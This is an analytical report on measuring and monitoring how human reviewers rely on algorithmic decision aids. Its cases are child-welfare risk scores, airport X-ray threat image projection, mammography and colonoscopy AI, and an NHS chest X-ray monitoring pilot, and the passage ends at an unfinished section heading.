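*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combined qualitative work with screeners and an analysis of county data. After the county supplied corrected data, the researchers repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The last row of the table follows from the researchers' counts of children by risk level.

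| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all high-risk children | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the screeners reduced the tool's disparity by 10.8 points. That figure compares the screeners' decisions with a policy that was never adopted, under which the county would have investigated 58% of all children. The overrides kept the tool from widening the disparity, which barely changed from the level in the screeners' own earlier decisions.

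One screener's reasoning suggests how this could happen. According to GroupLens's (2022) summary of the study, the screener checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. The score, however, uses old records of this kind.

A field experiment is a better way to measure what a score adds to human judgement. *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving child-protection workers access to a score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that the score may have led workers to compare low-scoring Black children with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype.

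The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and screeners using the tool were right for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now decline to say which is more accurate. Both analyses also used recalculated scores, so an "override" may be a disagreement with a score the screener never saw.

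### Why a judgement before the advice matters

The county's data contain the screener's final decision but not what the screener would have decided without the score. An investigation of a high-scoring family therefore looks the same in the data whether the score changed the screener's mind or the screener had already decided to investigate based on the caller's account.

Three finer measures separate these cases, and all of them need a judgement recorded before the person sees the advice. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer. It doesn't depend on who was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two measures that do:

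- Correct reliance on the model is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the model was right.
- Correct self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the model was wrong.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) shows the usual procedure. Participants judged whether a review was genuine, saw the model's prediction, and then judged again.

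Suppose two hotline offices each handle 1,000 reports. The model is wrong on 200 of them, and each office accepts 110 of those errors. On the 800 reports the model gets right, screeners in each office are wrong at first in 160 cases and switch to the right answer in 96 of those, so correct reliance on the model is 60%. Screeners change their minds only when the model disagrees with them.

| | Office A | Office B |
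|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, screener right at first | 120 | 190 |
| Of these, screener keeps the right answer | 90 | 90 |
| Correct self-reliance | 75% | 47% |
| Switching rate | 45% | 56% |
| Errors accepted after switching | 30 | 100 |
| Errors accepted without switching | 80 | 10 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong outputs accepted) | 55% | 55% |

The two offices have the same final results and the same override rate, 15.4%. When Office A's screeners accept a wrong score, they would usually have made the same mistake without the model, so they need better information about families. Office B's screeners usually know the right answer but abandon it when the model disagrees, so more training in assessing families would help them little.

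A person's initial judgement also lets an analyst compare actual decisions with the best that anyone could make by combining that judgement with the model's advice, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out.

At a hotline, the software could hide the score for a random sample of reports until the screener had entered a provisional decision. Deciding first may change how people respond to advice, so the sample would not perfectly represent normal work. The county would still need a reference label for each report, and planted cases would have one in advance.

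### What the research on reliance has measured

Little of the evidence in Raees and Papangelis's review comes from settings like a hotline. Of the 22 experiments, 20 recorded participants' judgements before showing them the advice. But 20 used lay people or crowd workers, seven simulated the model, and about half gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise.

Researchers also disagree on the measures. Ten of the studies measured only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. "Over-reliance" also has several definitions. An appendix to the review defines it as the number of switches from a right answer to a wrong one, divided by all initial disagreements. By that formula, Office A's rate is 30 out of 280, or 11%, instead of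 55%, so it would no longer set off a review trigger set at 20%.

Raees and Papangelis also found that most studies measure each interaction separately, and that few track how reliance changes as people gain experience or as the model's performance changes. This is a serious gap for monitoring, because a county needs to know how screeners will respond to the tool after using it for two years.

### Would routine signals have exposed the fault?

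An agency that does not record staff members' judgements before they see the advice has to rely on override rates, decision times and the reasons staff give.

**Override rate.** Screeners rejected 34% of the flags overall and 43% of the wrong ones. If they rejected 29% of the right ones, as the earlier estimate implies, the fault raised the overall rate by only five points. Measuring the overall rate to within five points either way takes about 320 flagged reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not say when the fault began, and if it was present at launch, there was no earlier rate to compare with.

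Breaking decisions down by score would have helped more. Screeners investigated around 30% of families with the lowest displayed scores, but only a very small fraction of those with the lowest recalculated scores. The county could have estimated a normal rate before launch by scoring old reports, although the contrast would have been weaker because screeners used to investigate more low-risk families. Counting only rejected flags would have missed the high rate of investigations at low displayed scores.

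De-Arteaga and colleagues did not analyse decision times or written reasons, so we can only infer how useful either would have been here. A screener who checks an implausible score against the records may take longer, but complicated families and slow databases also cause delays. Early decision times would also reflect staff learning a new tool. A rise in decision times might have prompted questions without pointing to the faulty inputs.

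The tool did not display its inputs, so screeners could not see that some were wrongly set to zero. They could see when a family with a long record had a very low score. If several screeners had noted this mismatch as a reason for doubting the score, an analyst would have known to check the history inputs, where the fault was.

Such notes would have stood out because staff usually complain of the opposite. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. When their decisions diverged from the scores, the caseworkers said the algorithm gave too much weight to historical data and lacked context. They also disregarded scores in the middle of the range, so an agency can expect few useful comments about errors there.

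Of the three signals, written reasons would probably have exposed the fault most clearly, if screeners had recorded them for low scores too. Allegheny required approval when a screener rejected a flag, but not when a screener investigated a low-scoring family. Screeners therefore had no natural occasion to explain those investigations, which held the best evidence of the fault.

The county could also have found the fault without the screeners' help by recalculating a sample of live scores. If one score in ten was wrong, a sample of 30 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one error.

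### When overrides are evidence about the model

Overrides can rise when staff behave exactly as before, because the model is producing more errors that they can recognise. A manager who sees a burst of overrides may still suspect the staff, as the older bank guidance did. If screeners always reject 29% of right flags and 43% of wrong ones, they reject 290 out of 1,000 when every flag is right and about 340 when 350 of the flags are wrong.

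The 340 rejected flags would include about 150 wrong ones, or 44%, compared with 30% of the accepted flags. Recalculating the scores for a random sample from each group would reveal the database fault and show that the screeners were rejecting wrong flags more often than right ones. If they had just grown hostile to the tool, the share of wrong flags would be about the same in both groups. A faulty input tends to lead many screeners to override the tool in similar cases, whereas a problem with a few screeners affects their decisions across all kinds of cases.

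A shortage of investigators could also increase overrides, because screeners would have to turn away more families whatever their scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the overall screen-in rate stayed near 45% because the agency investigates as many reports as its resources allow. The county should therefore check staffing before it blames the model or the screeners. If it responded to the burst by refusing all overrides, it would send social workers to about 150 families because of a database error.

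## Airport X-ray screening: testing reviewers with planted cases

Researchers could study how Allegheny's screeners handled wrong scores only because a software fault had produced some. Airports test their security officers deliberately, by adding images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of real bags and counting how many the officers find. The added images are planted cases, which are test cases with known answers that an organisation puts into a reviewer's normal work.

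### How threat image projection works

The airport version is called threat image projection. As described in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), software projects a stored X-ray image of a threat onto 1% to 4% of passengers' cabin bags, at a random position. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the projected image. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who overlooks a planted threat gets a message saying so. The system records every response, so each screener has a running detection rate.

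The planted images also serve as practice. Real bombs almost never appear, and people who search for something very rare are more likely to overlook it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that many countries require planted images and that authorities also use them to identify officers who detect too few threats. The European Union requires additional training for screeners who score below a threshold, and these screeners often must recertify before screening bags again. Some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

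### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

The hit rate is the share of planted threats that a screener reports. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%, so the hit rate means little without the screener's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless bags reported as threats. The sensitivity index d′ combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

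| Screener | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 0.84 | −1.64 | 2.5 |
| B | 90% | 19% | 1.28 | −0.88 | 2.2 |

Screener B finds more threats, but A is better at telling threats from harmless bags. If A flagged bags more readily, A could also find 90% of threats, with a false-alarm rate of about 11%. A manager who looked only at hit rates would mistakenly retrain A instead of B.

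Screeners differ widely in how readily they raise an alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that cabin screeners' alarm rates for bags without a planted threat ranged from 0% to 19%. These are not true false-alarm rates, because they include alarms for real threats. Screeners usually inspect checked baggage away from the passengers, so the system can show them complete stored images of bags. In this study, half of those images showed harmless bags, which made it possible to measure a true false-alarm rate. A hospital that plants cases should likewise include healthy patients so that it can measure false alarms.

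### How many planted cases a score needs

Suppose a reader finds 80% of the planted cases. The uncertainty depends heavily on how many there were:

| Planted cases | Found | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

If a department retrained everyone who found fewer than 14 of 20 planted cases, a reader with a true catch rate of 80% would have a 9% chance of failing. Among 30 such readers, two or three would fail by bad luck. A reader with a true rate of 60% would have a 25% chance of passing. With 200 cases and the same limit of 70%, each of these mistakes would happen less than 0.5% of the time.

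Psychologists usually ask instead how well the scores separate one person from another. They measure this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Buser and colleagues calculated it from 1.2 million responses by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. On average, a screener had to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The researchers consider 0.7 sufficient for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would inspect about 7,400 bags before seeing 214 planted images.

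The number of images needed also grew over time. A reliability of 0.8 took 159 images in the first half-year and 324 by the eighth, when 82% of the screeners had seen fewer than that. Average hit rates had risen above 90%, which left little room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the images. Hofer and Schwaninger had the same problem with easy cabin images, where the two halves of a screener's record never correlated above 0.58. With harder images of checked bags, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16.

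A reliable score could still measure the wrong skill, so Buser and colleagues compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items. A hit rate one standard deviation higher on the planted images was associated with about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores help to compare screeners or periods, but they overstate the share of real threats staff would find, because hit rates were higher for planted images than in the covert tests.

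### Screeners with an automatic detector

Some X-ray machines mark possible explosives for the screener. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2019, *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*) tested 118 airport screeners in a simulated task. One group worked unaided, and the others each used one of three detectors of differing reliability. They found that screeners were less likely to act on alarms when fewer of them were genuine. One detector raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags, and only 30% of its alarms were genuine. Screeners using it ignored about half of the true alarms for difficult targets. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, a form of under-reliance.

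At a real airport, the share of genuine alarms would be far lower. If one bag in 100,000 contained explosives and the detector caught all of them, a 20% false-alarm rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms for every true one. The paper advises giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half of the alarms are genuine. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* found that letting the machine's decision stand led to better detection than letting screeners resolve alarms on screen, but also produced slightly more false alarms. Screeners with less than a year's experience benefited substantially from the detector.

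A false alarm can also distract screeners from a threat elsewhere in the bag. In another experiment, screeners missed more knives when an explosives detector marked the wrong part of the image than when it marked nothing. The mammography research more directly measures what happens to reviewers' accuracy when a detector fails to mark a threat.

### Deliberately wrong suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They showed the radiologists a suggested category for each mammogram that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

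| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital with a good model would see little difference between junior and senior staff in routine results. Planted errors can reveal the difference before a real model failure does.

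The last column implies that over-reliance was at most about 80%, 75% and 55% in the three groups. The actual rates may be lower, because a radiologist could reject the wrong category and choose another wrong one. As Diagnostic Imaging reports, the experiment also had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, so some of these errors might have happened anyway.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial detector. For the 14 cancers that the detector missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. For the 14 healthy patients it wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The readers seem to have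 dismissed many false marks but taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. The study was small, and the aided reading always came second. Still, a hospital that planted only false alarms could miss the more dangerous form of over-reliance, so its test set should include cancers that the model does not mark.

Planted errors also make the model look less reliable. If it is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the hospital adds 30 cases with wrong outputs, the error rate readers see rises from 10% to 12.6%. Readers who get feedback may come to trust the model less than they should. The hospital can limit this by also planting correct outputs, in roughly the model's normal proportions, but it then needs more cases to measure over-reliance. To reduce over-reliance, Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how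 the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions.

### Loss of unaided skill

Wrong suggestions test how people work with a model, but a hospital also needs to know how well they work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date.

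In examinations without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the mix of patients and the pace of work may have changed. The study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the instrument. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall,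 which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced. In the randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, however, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. Later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have lost more skill than AI could make up for, or AI may help less in practice than in trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that a three-month trial at her own hospital found no significant benefit. She adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly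 assigned to that group.

In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when a tool does a task reliably, doctors may practise that task less and focus on other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. In the same correspondence, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own work hypothesis-generating.

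Later publications have not settled the question. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. In a study that compared examinations with and without AI, doctors detected more high-grade adenomas (4.6% against 3.0%) and invasive cancers (1.8% against 0.7%) in the group examined without AI, but *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) notes that the absolute numbers were small. Mori told Scientific American that there is no established remedy, so practice without AI is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is unproven.

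A hospital can copy the Polish measurement, but only for groups of doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 34 each after the introduction, far too few to judge any one of them.

### Objections and safeguards

**Staff may recognise planted cases.** Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners considered about a third of planted cabin images unrealistic. They recommend checking images for visible artefacts and replacing the easiest ones when the average hit rate approaches 90%. Complete stored images, such as those for checked bags, can be inspected more carefully before use. Covert tests separately check real detection. They also counter a side effect of immediate feedback, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no planted threat.

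Readers in the Nottingham study took a median of 25 to 34 seconds per case, depending on the number of marks. At 30 seconds each, 200 planted mammograms would take a reader 100 minutes, not counting the work of preparing them. If the hospital only wants a catch rate for the department, it can split the cases among 20 readers, who would each spend five minutes on ten cases. It would learn very little about any individual reader from those results.

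**Planted cases could harm real patients.** At an airport, the fictional threat disappears after the screener responds, and the screener inspects the real bag again. A planted mammogram in a hospital's live records could lead to a recall letter or a wrong entry in someone's history. A deliberately wrong suggestion for a real patient would be worse, because the radiologist might accept it. The hospital should use old cases with established diagnoses under fictitious identities, prevent their reports from leaving the test system, and reveal each case as soon as the radiologist has answered. Urgent work should come first. A separate test session is safer still, but radiologists will know they are being tested and may take more care than usual. For colonoscopy, which is a live examination of the patient, the hospital could use recorded videos.

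**Safety monitoring can become staff surveillance.** Once scores affect pay or discipline, staff have a reason to raise them by any means. If only hits count, they can do so by reporting more bags or recalling more patients, as screener B does. Managers should therefore also consider false alarms, and should tell staff before testing begins what the scores are for and who can see them. Department-wide scores are enough for routine monitoring. Before an individual score leads to compulsory retraining, it should meet the reliability standard of 0.8, and the person should be able to retake the test on new cases. If most readers' scores fall together, the hospital should check the difficulty of the planted cases, the workload and the model before retraining anyone.

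## NHS chest X-rays: one monitor for images, outputs and readers

Planted cases work because someone has established the right answers in advance. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe and found that the most common way to monitor AI tools was similarly laborious, with past AI results compared with radiologists' reports by hand. The London company Newton's Tree has built a monitor that needs no right answers, the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS). It tracks the images that go into a tool, the findings that come out, and how often readers agree with those findings.

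Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried a single monitor for images, outputs and readers on chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. At one trust, readers agreed with the AI tools increasingly often over three months. The study had no correct answers to check the readings against, so it could not show whether the readers were getting better or worse.

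### Two trusts, two tools and eight readers

The study was a retrospective simulation in which the researchers ran stored X-rays from before September 2024, 898 at site 1 and 564 at site 2, through two commercial tools. "Federated" here means that the images stayed on each hospital's network and only aggregate results left it. On average, results reached the dashboard 20 seconds after an image arrived. The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), included FAMOS in a pilot programme. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* names the trusts as Leeds and Glasgow and the tools' makers as Qure.ai and Annalise. Its description of the readers indicates that Leeds is site 1.

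Each site had four readers, two for each tool. In each of ten sessions, a reader reviewed 18 X-rays and accepted or rejected the tool's output for each one. To accept an output, the reader had to agree with every finding the tool reported. Someone who agreed with 95% of findings would accept about 86% of outputs with three findings but only 60% of outputs with ten. The rule covered only reported findings, so a reader could accept an output that had missed a tumour. The readers did not see the original radiology reports, and no patient's care depended on their answers.

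### Unusual images

The first monitor looks for X-rays that differ from the rest. A Microsoft model called RAD-DINO turns each image into a long list of numbers. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the images vary most and describes each image by its position along them. Luis and colleagues kept 27 directions, which accounted for 88% of the variation at site 1. Hotelling's T² combines the 27 positions into one distance from the average image. *Evaluation of the feasibility of anomaly detection for dose management*, which applies the method to scanner doses, gives the formula:

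T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the image's position, μ the average position and Σ the covariance matrix. Principal components are uncorrelated, so T² is the sum of 27 squared z-scores, one for each component. An image one standard deviation from the average on every component scores 27. The study's limit was 53.3, which an image could reach by lying 1.4 standard deviations from the average on all 27 components, or 7.3 on one and at the average on the rest.

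Seventy-eight of the 898 images, or 8.7%, exceeded the limit, largely because of how the researchers chose it. They resampled the images 1,000 times and set the limit slightly above the 90th percentile of the images' own scores, so a little under 10% had to exceed it whether the images were good or bad. The textbook method, which assumes that the positions follow a normal distribution, would have worked poorly here because the real scores were much more spread out. Under that assumption, a limit of 53.3 would flag about two of the images. To detect change, a hospital has to fix the limit using a reference period and count how many later images exceed it. With 300 images a month, a rise from 9% to 15% would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

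Most of the 78 flagged images had something unusual about them. Luis and colleagues say 90% had true quality issues, but they give their counts out of 66 images, which is 85% of those flagged. Poor positioning affected 43 images, implants or medical devices 16, and artefacts 12, with some images in more than one group. Luis and colleagues do not report how common these problems were among the 820 unflagged images, so it is unclear how many the monitor missed.

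T² also leaves out the 12% of variation outside the 27 directions, where a new kind of artefact might appear. Chemists who use the method often add a second statistic to cover this. *Micro-Fourier-transform infrared reflectance spectroscopy as tool for probing IgG glycosylation*, for instance, also uses Q-residuals, which measure how much of a sample the retained components fail to describe. Using a single average can also cause problems. In an interim analysis, the MHRA reported four clusters among Glasgow's images, probably because the images came from four hospitals. An image halfway between clusters may have a low T² even though it doesn't resemble any hospital's normal images. Separate limits for each hospital would help.

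### The tools' findings

The second monitor checks whether a tool reports each finding about as often as it used to. For every finding, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to baseline images, which gave the probability p of a positive output for a patient of a given age and sex. They then ran a risk-adjusted cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from industrial quality control that surgeons use to track deaths and complications. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give the score for each case when the chart is looking for odds that have risen by a factor R:

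positive output: ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))

negative output: ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

For a doubling of the odds, R is 2. If p is 0.10, the divisor is 1.1, so a positive output scores +0.598 and a negative one −0.095. One positive therefore outweighs six negatives. The chart adds up the scores but never drops below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

While positives stay at 10% of images, the average score is −0.026 and the total keeps falling back to zero. If the odds of a positive double, positives rise to 18% of images and the average score becomes +0.031. With a control limit of 3.4, which Steiner and Woodall used for a 10% event rate, the chart would then signal after roughly 90 images on average. Six positives in a row would always trigger a signal.

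The chart can't drop below zero, so a quiet period can't leave it far below its alarm limit, as can happen with the betting tests, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. At a limit of 3.4, it raises one about every 1,300 cases, or every 13 days at a hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day, and each such chart adds its own. Luis and colleagues instead simulated 5,000 runs for each finding and chose limits that gave about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole study. A hospital that monitors indefinitely would have to state the period that the 5% covers.

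A second set of charts tested for a halving of the odds, which takes longer to detect when a finding is rare. If a tool that used to report a finding in 1% of images stops reporting it altogether, each negative output adds only 0.005 to the chart's total, so even a limit of 2 would take 400 images to reach.

Results exist only for site 1, where the charts produced four signals. One tool began to report diffuse upper airspace opacity more often, and aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta less often. The other reported mediastinal masses more often. Luis and colleagues think the small number of signals suggests that the method can give clear triggers without sending staff too many alerts.

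Chance alone could have produced four signals. The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for running many charts, and they do not state how many they ran. According to the NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Enabling safe and rapid AI deployment at scale*, one chest X-ray tool that Leeds evaluated on the same platform can identify up to 85 findings. Two charts per finding would make 170, and if each had a 5% chance of a false signal, a hospital should expect eight or nine false signals. With 40 findings across both tools, it should expect four.

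A small baseline can also cause false signals. If a tool reports a finding in 2% of images, a baseline of 200 images would contain four positives on average, but there is a 24% chance of two or fewer. The chart's expected rate would then be 1% or less, and the tool's usual 2% would appear to be at least double the expected rate.

Neither company updated its tool during the study, so if any of the four signals was real, it must have come from the images. Because the adjustment covered only age and sex, a later batch with more inpatients could have changed the charts without any fault in the tools.

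### Rising agreement at site 2

For the readers, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression at each site:

logit P(accept) = β₀ + β₁ · session + u

The term u lets each reader start from a different level of agreement, and β₁ is the change in log-odds from one session to the next.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | 0.941 | 0.832 |
| β₁ | −0.010 | 0.074 |
| 95% interval for β₁ | −0.066 to 0.046 | 0.012 to 0.137 |
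| p-value for β₁ | .721 | .020 |
| Fitted agreement at session 0 | 72% | 70% |
| Fitted agreement at session 10 | 70% | 83% |

The last two rows convert log-odds to percentages. At site 2, the log-odds after ten sessions are 0.832 + 10 × 0.074 = 1.572, or 83%. With the starting point held fixed, the interval for β₁ gives a range of 72% to 90%. The evidence that the sites differ from each other is weaker than it looks from the two p-values. The difference between the slopes is 0.084, with a standard error of about 0.042, which is only just significant at the 5% level.

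The researchers also drew a chart for each reader. It keeps a running total of the differences between the reader's decisions (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and a reference rate. Curved limits show how far the total could move by chance. No reader's total crossed a limit. At site 2, Reader 2's total came close to the upper limit, Reader 3's drifted downwards, and those of Readers 1 and 4 showed no sustained trend.

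The results differ partly because the regression pooled 720 decisions, while each chart had 180. At the reference rate of 70%, a reader would be expected to accept 126 outputs. A reader who followed the fitted curve would accept 139, or 13 more. The standard deviation from chance is six, so this excess would still have been within the usual limits of three standard deviations at the end of the study. Halfway through, the excess would have been less than four.

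The reader charts share a name with the charts for the tools' findings but, unlike them, have no floor at zero. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe this simpler kind as intuitive but poor at detecting change, because good runs can mask bad ones. Steiner and Woodall simulated surgeons who had six deaths in a row just before their hundredth patient. At the hundredth patient, a chart with widening limits was signalling in 32% of cases and a CUSUM with a floor in all of them.

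The 70% reference rate given by Luis and colleagues also seems odd, because the fitted curve averages about 77% over the ten sessions. With a 70% reference, the four charts should have ended about 12 acceptances above zero on average, or nearly 50 in total. The charts described can hardly add up to that, since one rises but stays within its limit, two have no trend and one falls. The description fits much better if the reference was the readers' average over the whole study. On such a chart, a steady rise would appear only as a dip of about three acceptances in the first half and a return to zero in the second.

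The regression may, however, have overstated the evidence for a trend. It gave each reader a separate starting level but assumed that all four changed at the same rate, and the charts suggest that they did not. In simulations, *Accessible analysis of longitudinal data with linear mixed effects models* found that this assumption severely inflates false positives when the rates differ. If the four slopes were 0.25, 0.08, 0.02 and −0.05, their average would be 0.075, almost exactly the published figure, but treating the readers as a sample of four would give a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.28. The MHRA also warned that a single reader could account for the trend.

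### Justified trust or over-reliance

Even if the rise was real, its meaning depends on which outputs the readers had started to accept. Like the override rate, the agreement rate does not show this. Suppose the tool's output is wrong for 200 of 1,000 images. Agreement could rise from 70% to 83% in two very different ways:

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Agreement | Accepted-error rate |
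|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 640 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 70% | 6% |
| Justified trust | 770 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 83% | 6% |
| Over-reliance | 640 of 800 | 190 of 200 | 83% | 19% |

In the second row, the readers no longer reject good outputs and make the right choice for 910 images instead of 780. In the third, they now catch almost no errors and make the right choice for only 650.

Both accounts are plausible. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described learning where a tool tends to go wrong, rechecking those findings and becoming more accepting of the rest. Site 2's readers may also have got used to the tool's terminology and stopped rejecting outputs over wording. But the same interviews suggest that less experienced readers rely on AI more readily, and the MHRA reports that all four Glasgow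 readers were trainees and that some of their sessions took place on night shifts or in the early morning. The Leeds readers, three radiographers with over ten years' experience and one trainee, worked normal hours. Because the sites differed in both experience and working conditions, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

The readers also received no feedback on whether they were right. In the chat-assistant experiment described at the start, people without feedback followed bad advice at least as often as good advice. That result is only slight evidence against the favourable interpretation, because radiology trainees can check an output against the image, whereas the experiment's participants could not check the advice in this way.

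Luis and colleagues state that the data cannot distinguish appropriate trust from automation bias, though they describe the pattern in their abstract as "suggesting evolving automation bias". The MHRA went further, writing that the pilot had identified "a pattern of over-reliance" at one hospital site. So did Haris Shuaib, who wrote in Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* that clinicians at one site had accepted AI outputs "without sufficient scrutiny". Shuaib is an author of the study and the chief executive of Newton's Tree, where some of the other authors also work. A product that detects automation bias is easier to sell than one that detects an ambiguous trend, so these claims need support from someone without a stake in the platform.

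Reference labels would answer most of the question, and the researchers nearly had them, because they included only X-rays that already had a radiology report. Comparing accepted outputs with those reports would have given a first indication, although reports contain errors too. A panel of senior radiologists could provide better labels without much work. All four readers at a site reviewed the same 180 images, so labelling those images would be enough to score 720 decisions. If 20% of outputs were wrong, there would be about 72 decisions on wrong outputs in the first five sessions and 72 in the last five, enough to show clearly a rise in over-reliance from 30% to 60%.

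*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, shows how much such labels add. Consultants and junior residents agreed with the AI at similar rates, in 84% and 81% of readings. But when they disagreed, the AI was right 55% of the time against consultants and 67% against junior residents. Rising agreement would therefore be a better sign among junior residents, provided they deferred to the AI when it was right.

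Recording each reader's judgement before they see the output would show who changed their mind, and recording their reason might show why. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents changed a mammogram's category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. FAMOS collected reasons only when readers rejected an output, so it had none for acceptances, which were increasing. Planting wrong outputs would be the most direct way to measure over-reliance.

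### Lost data and untested responses

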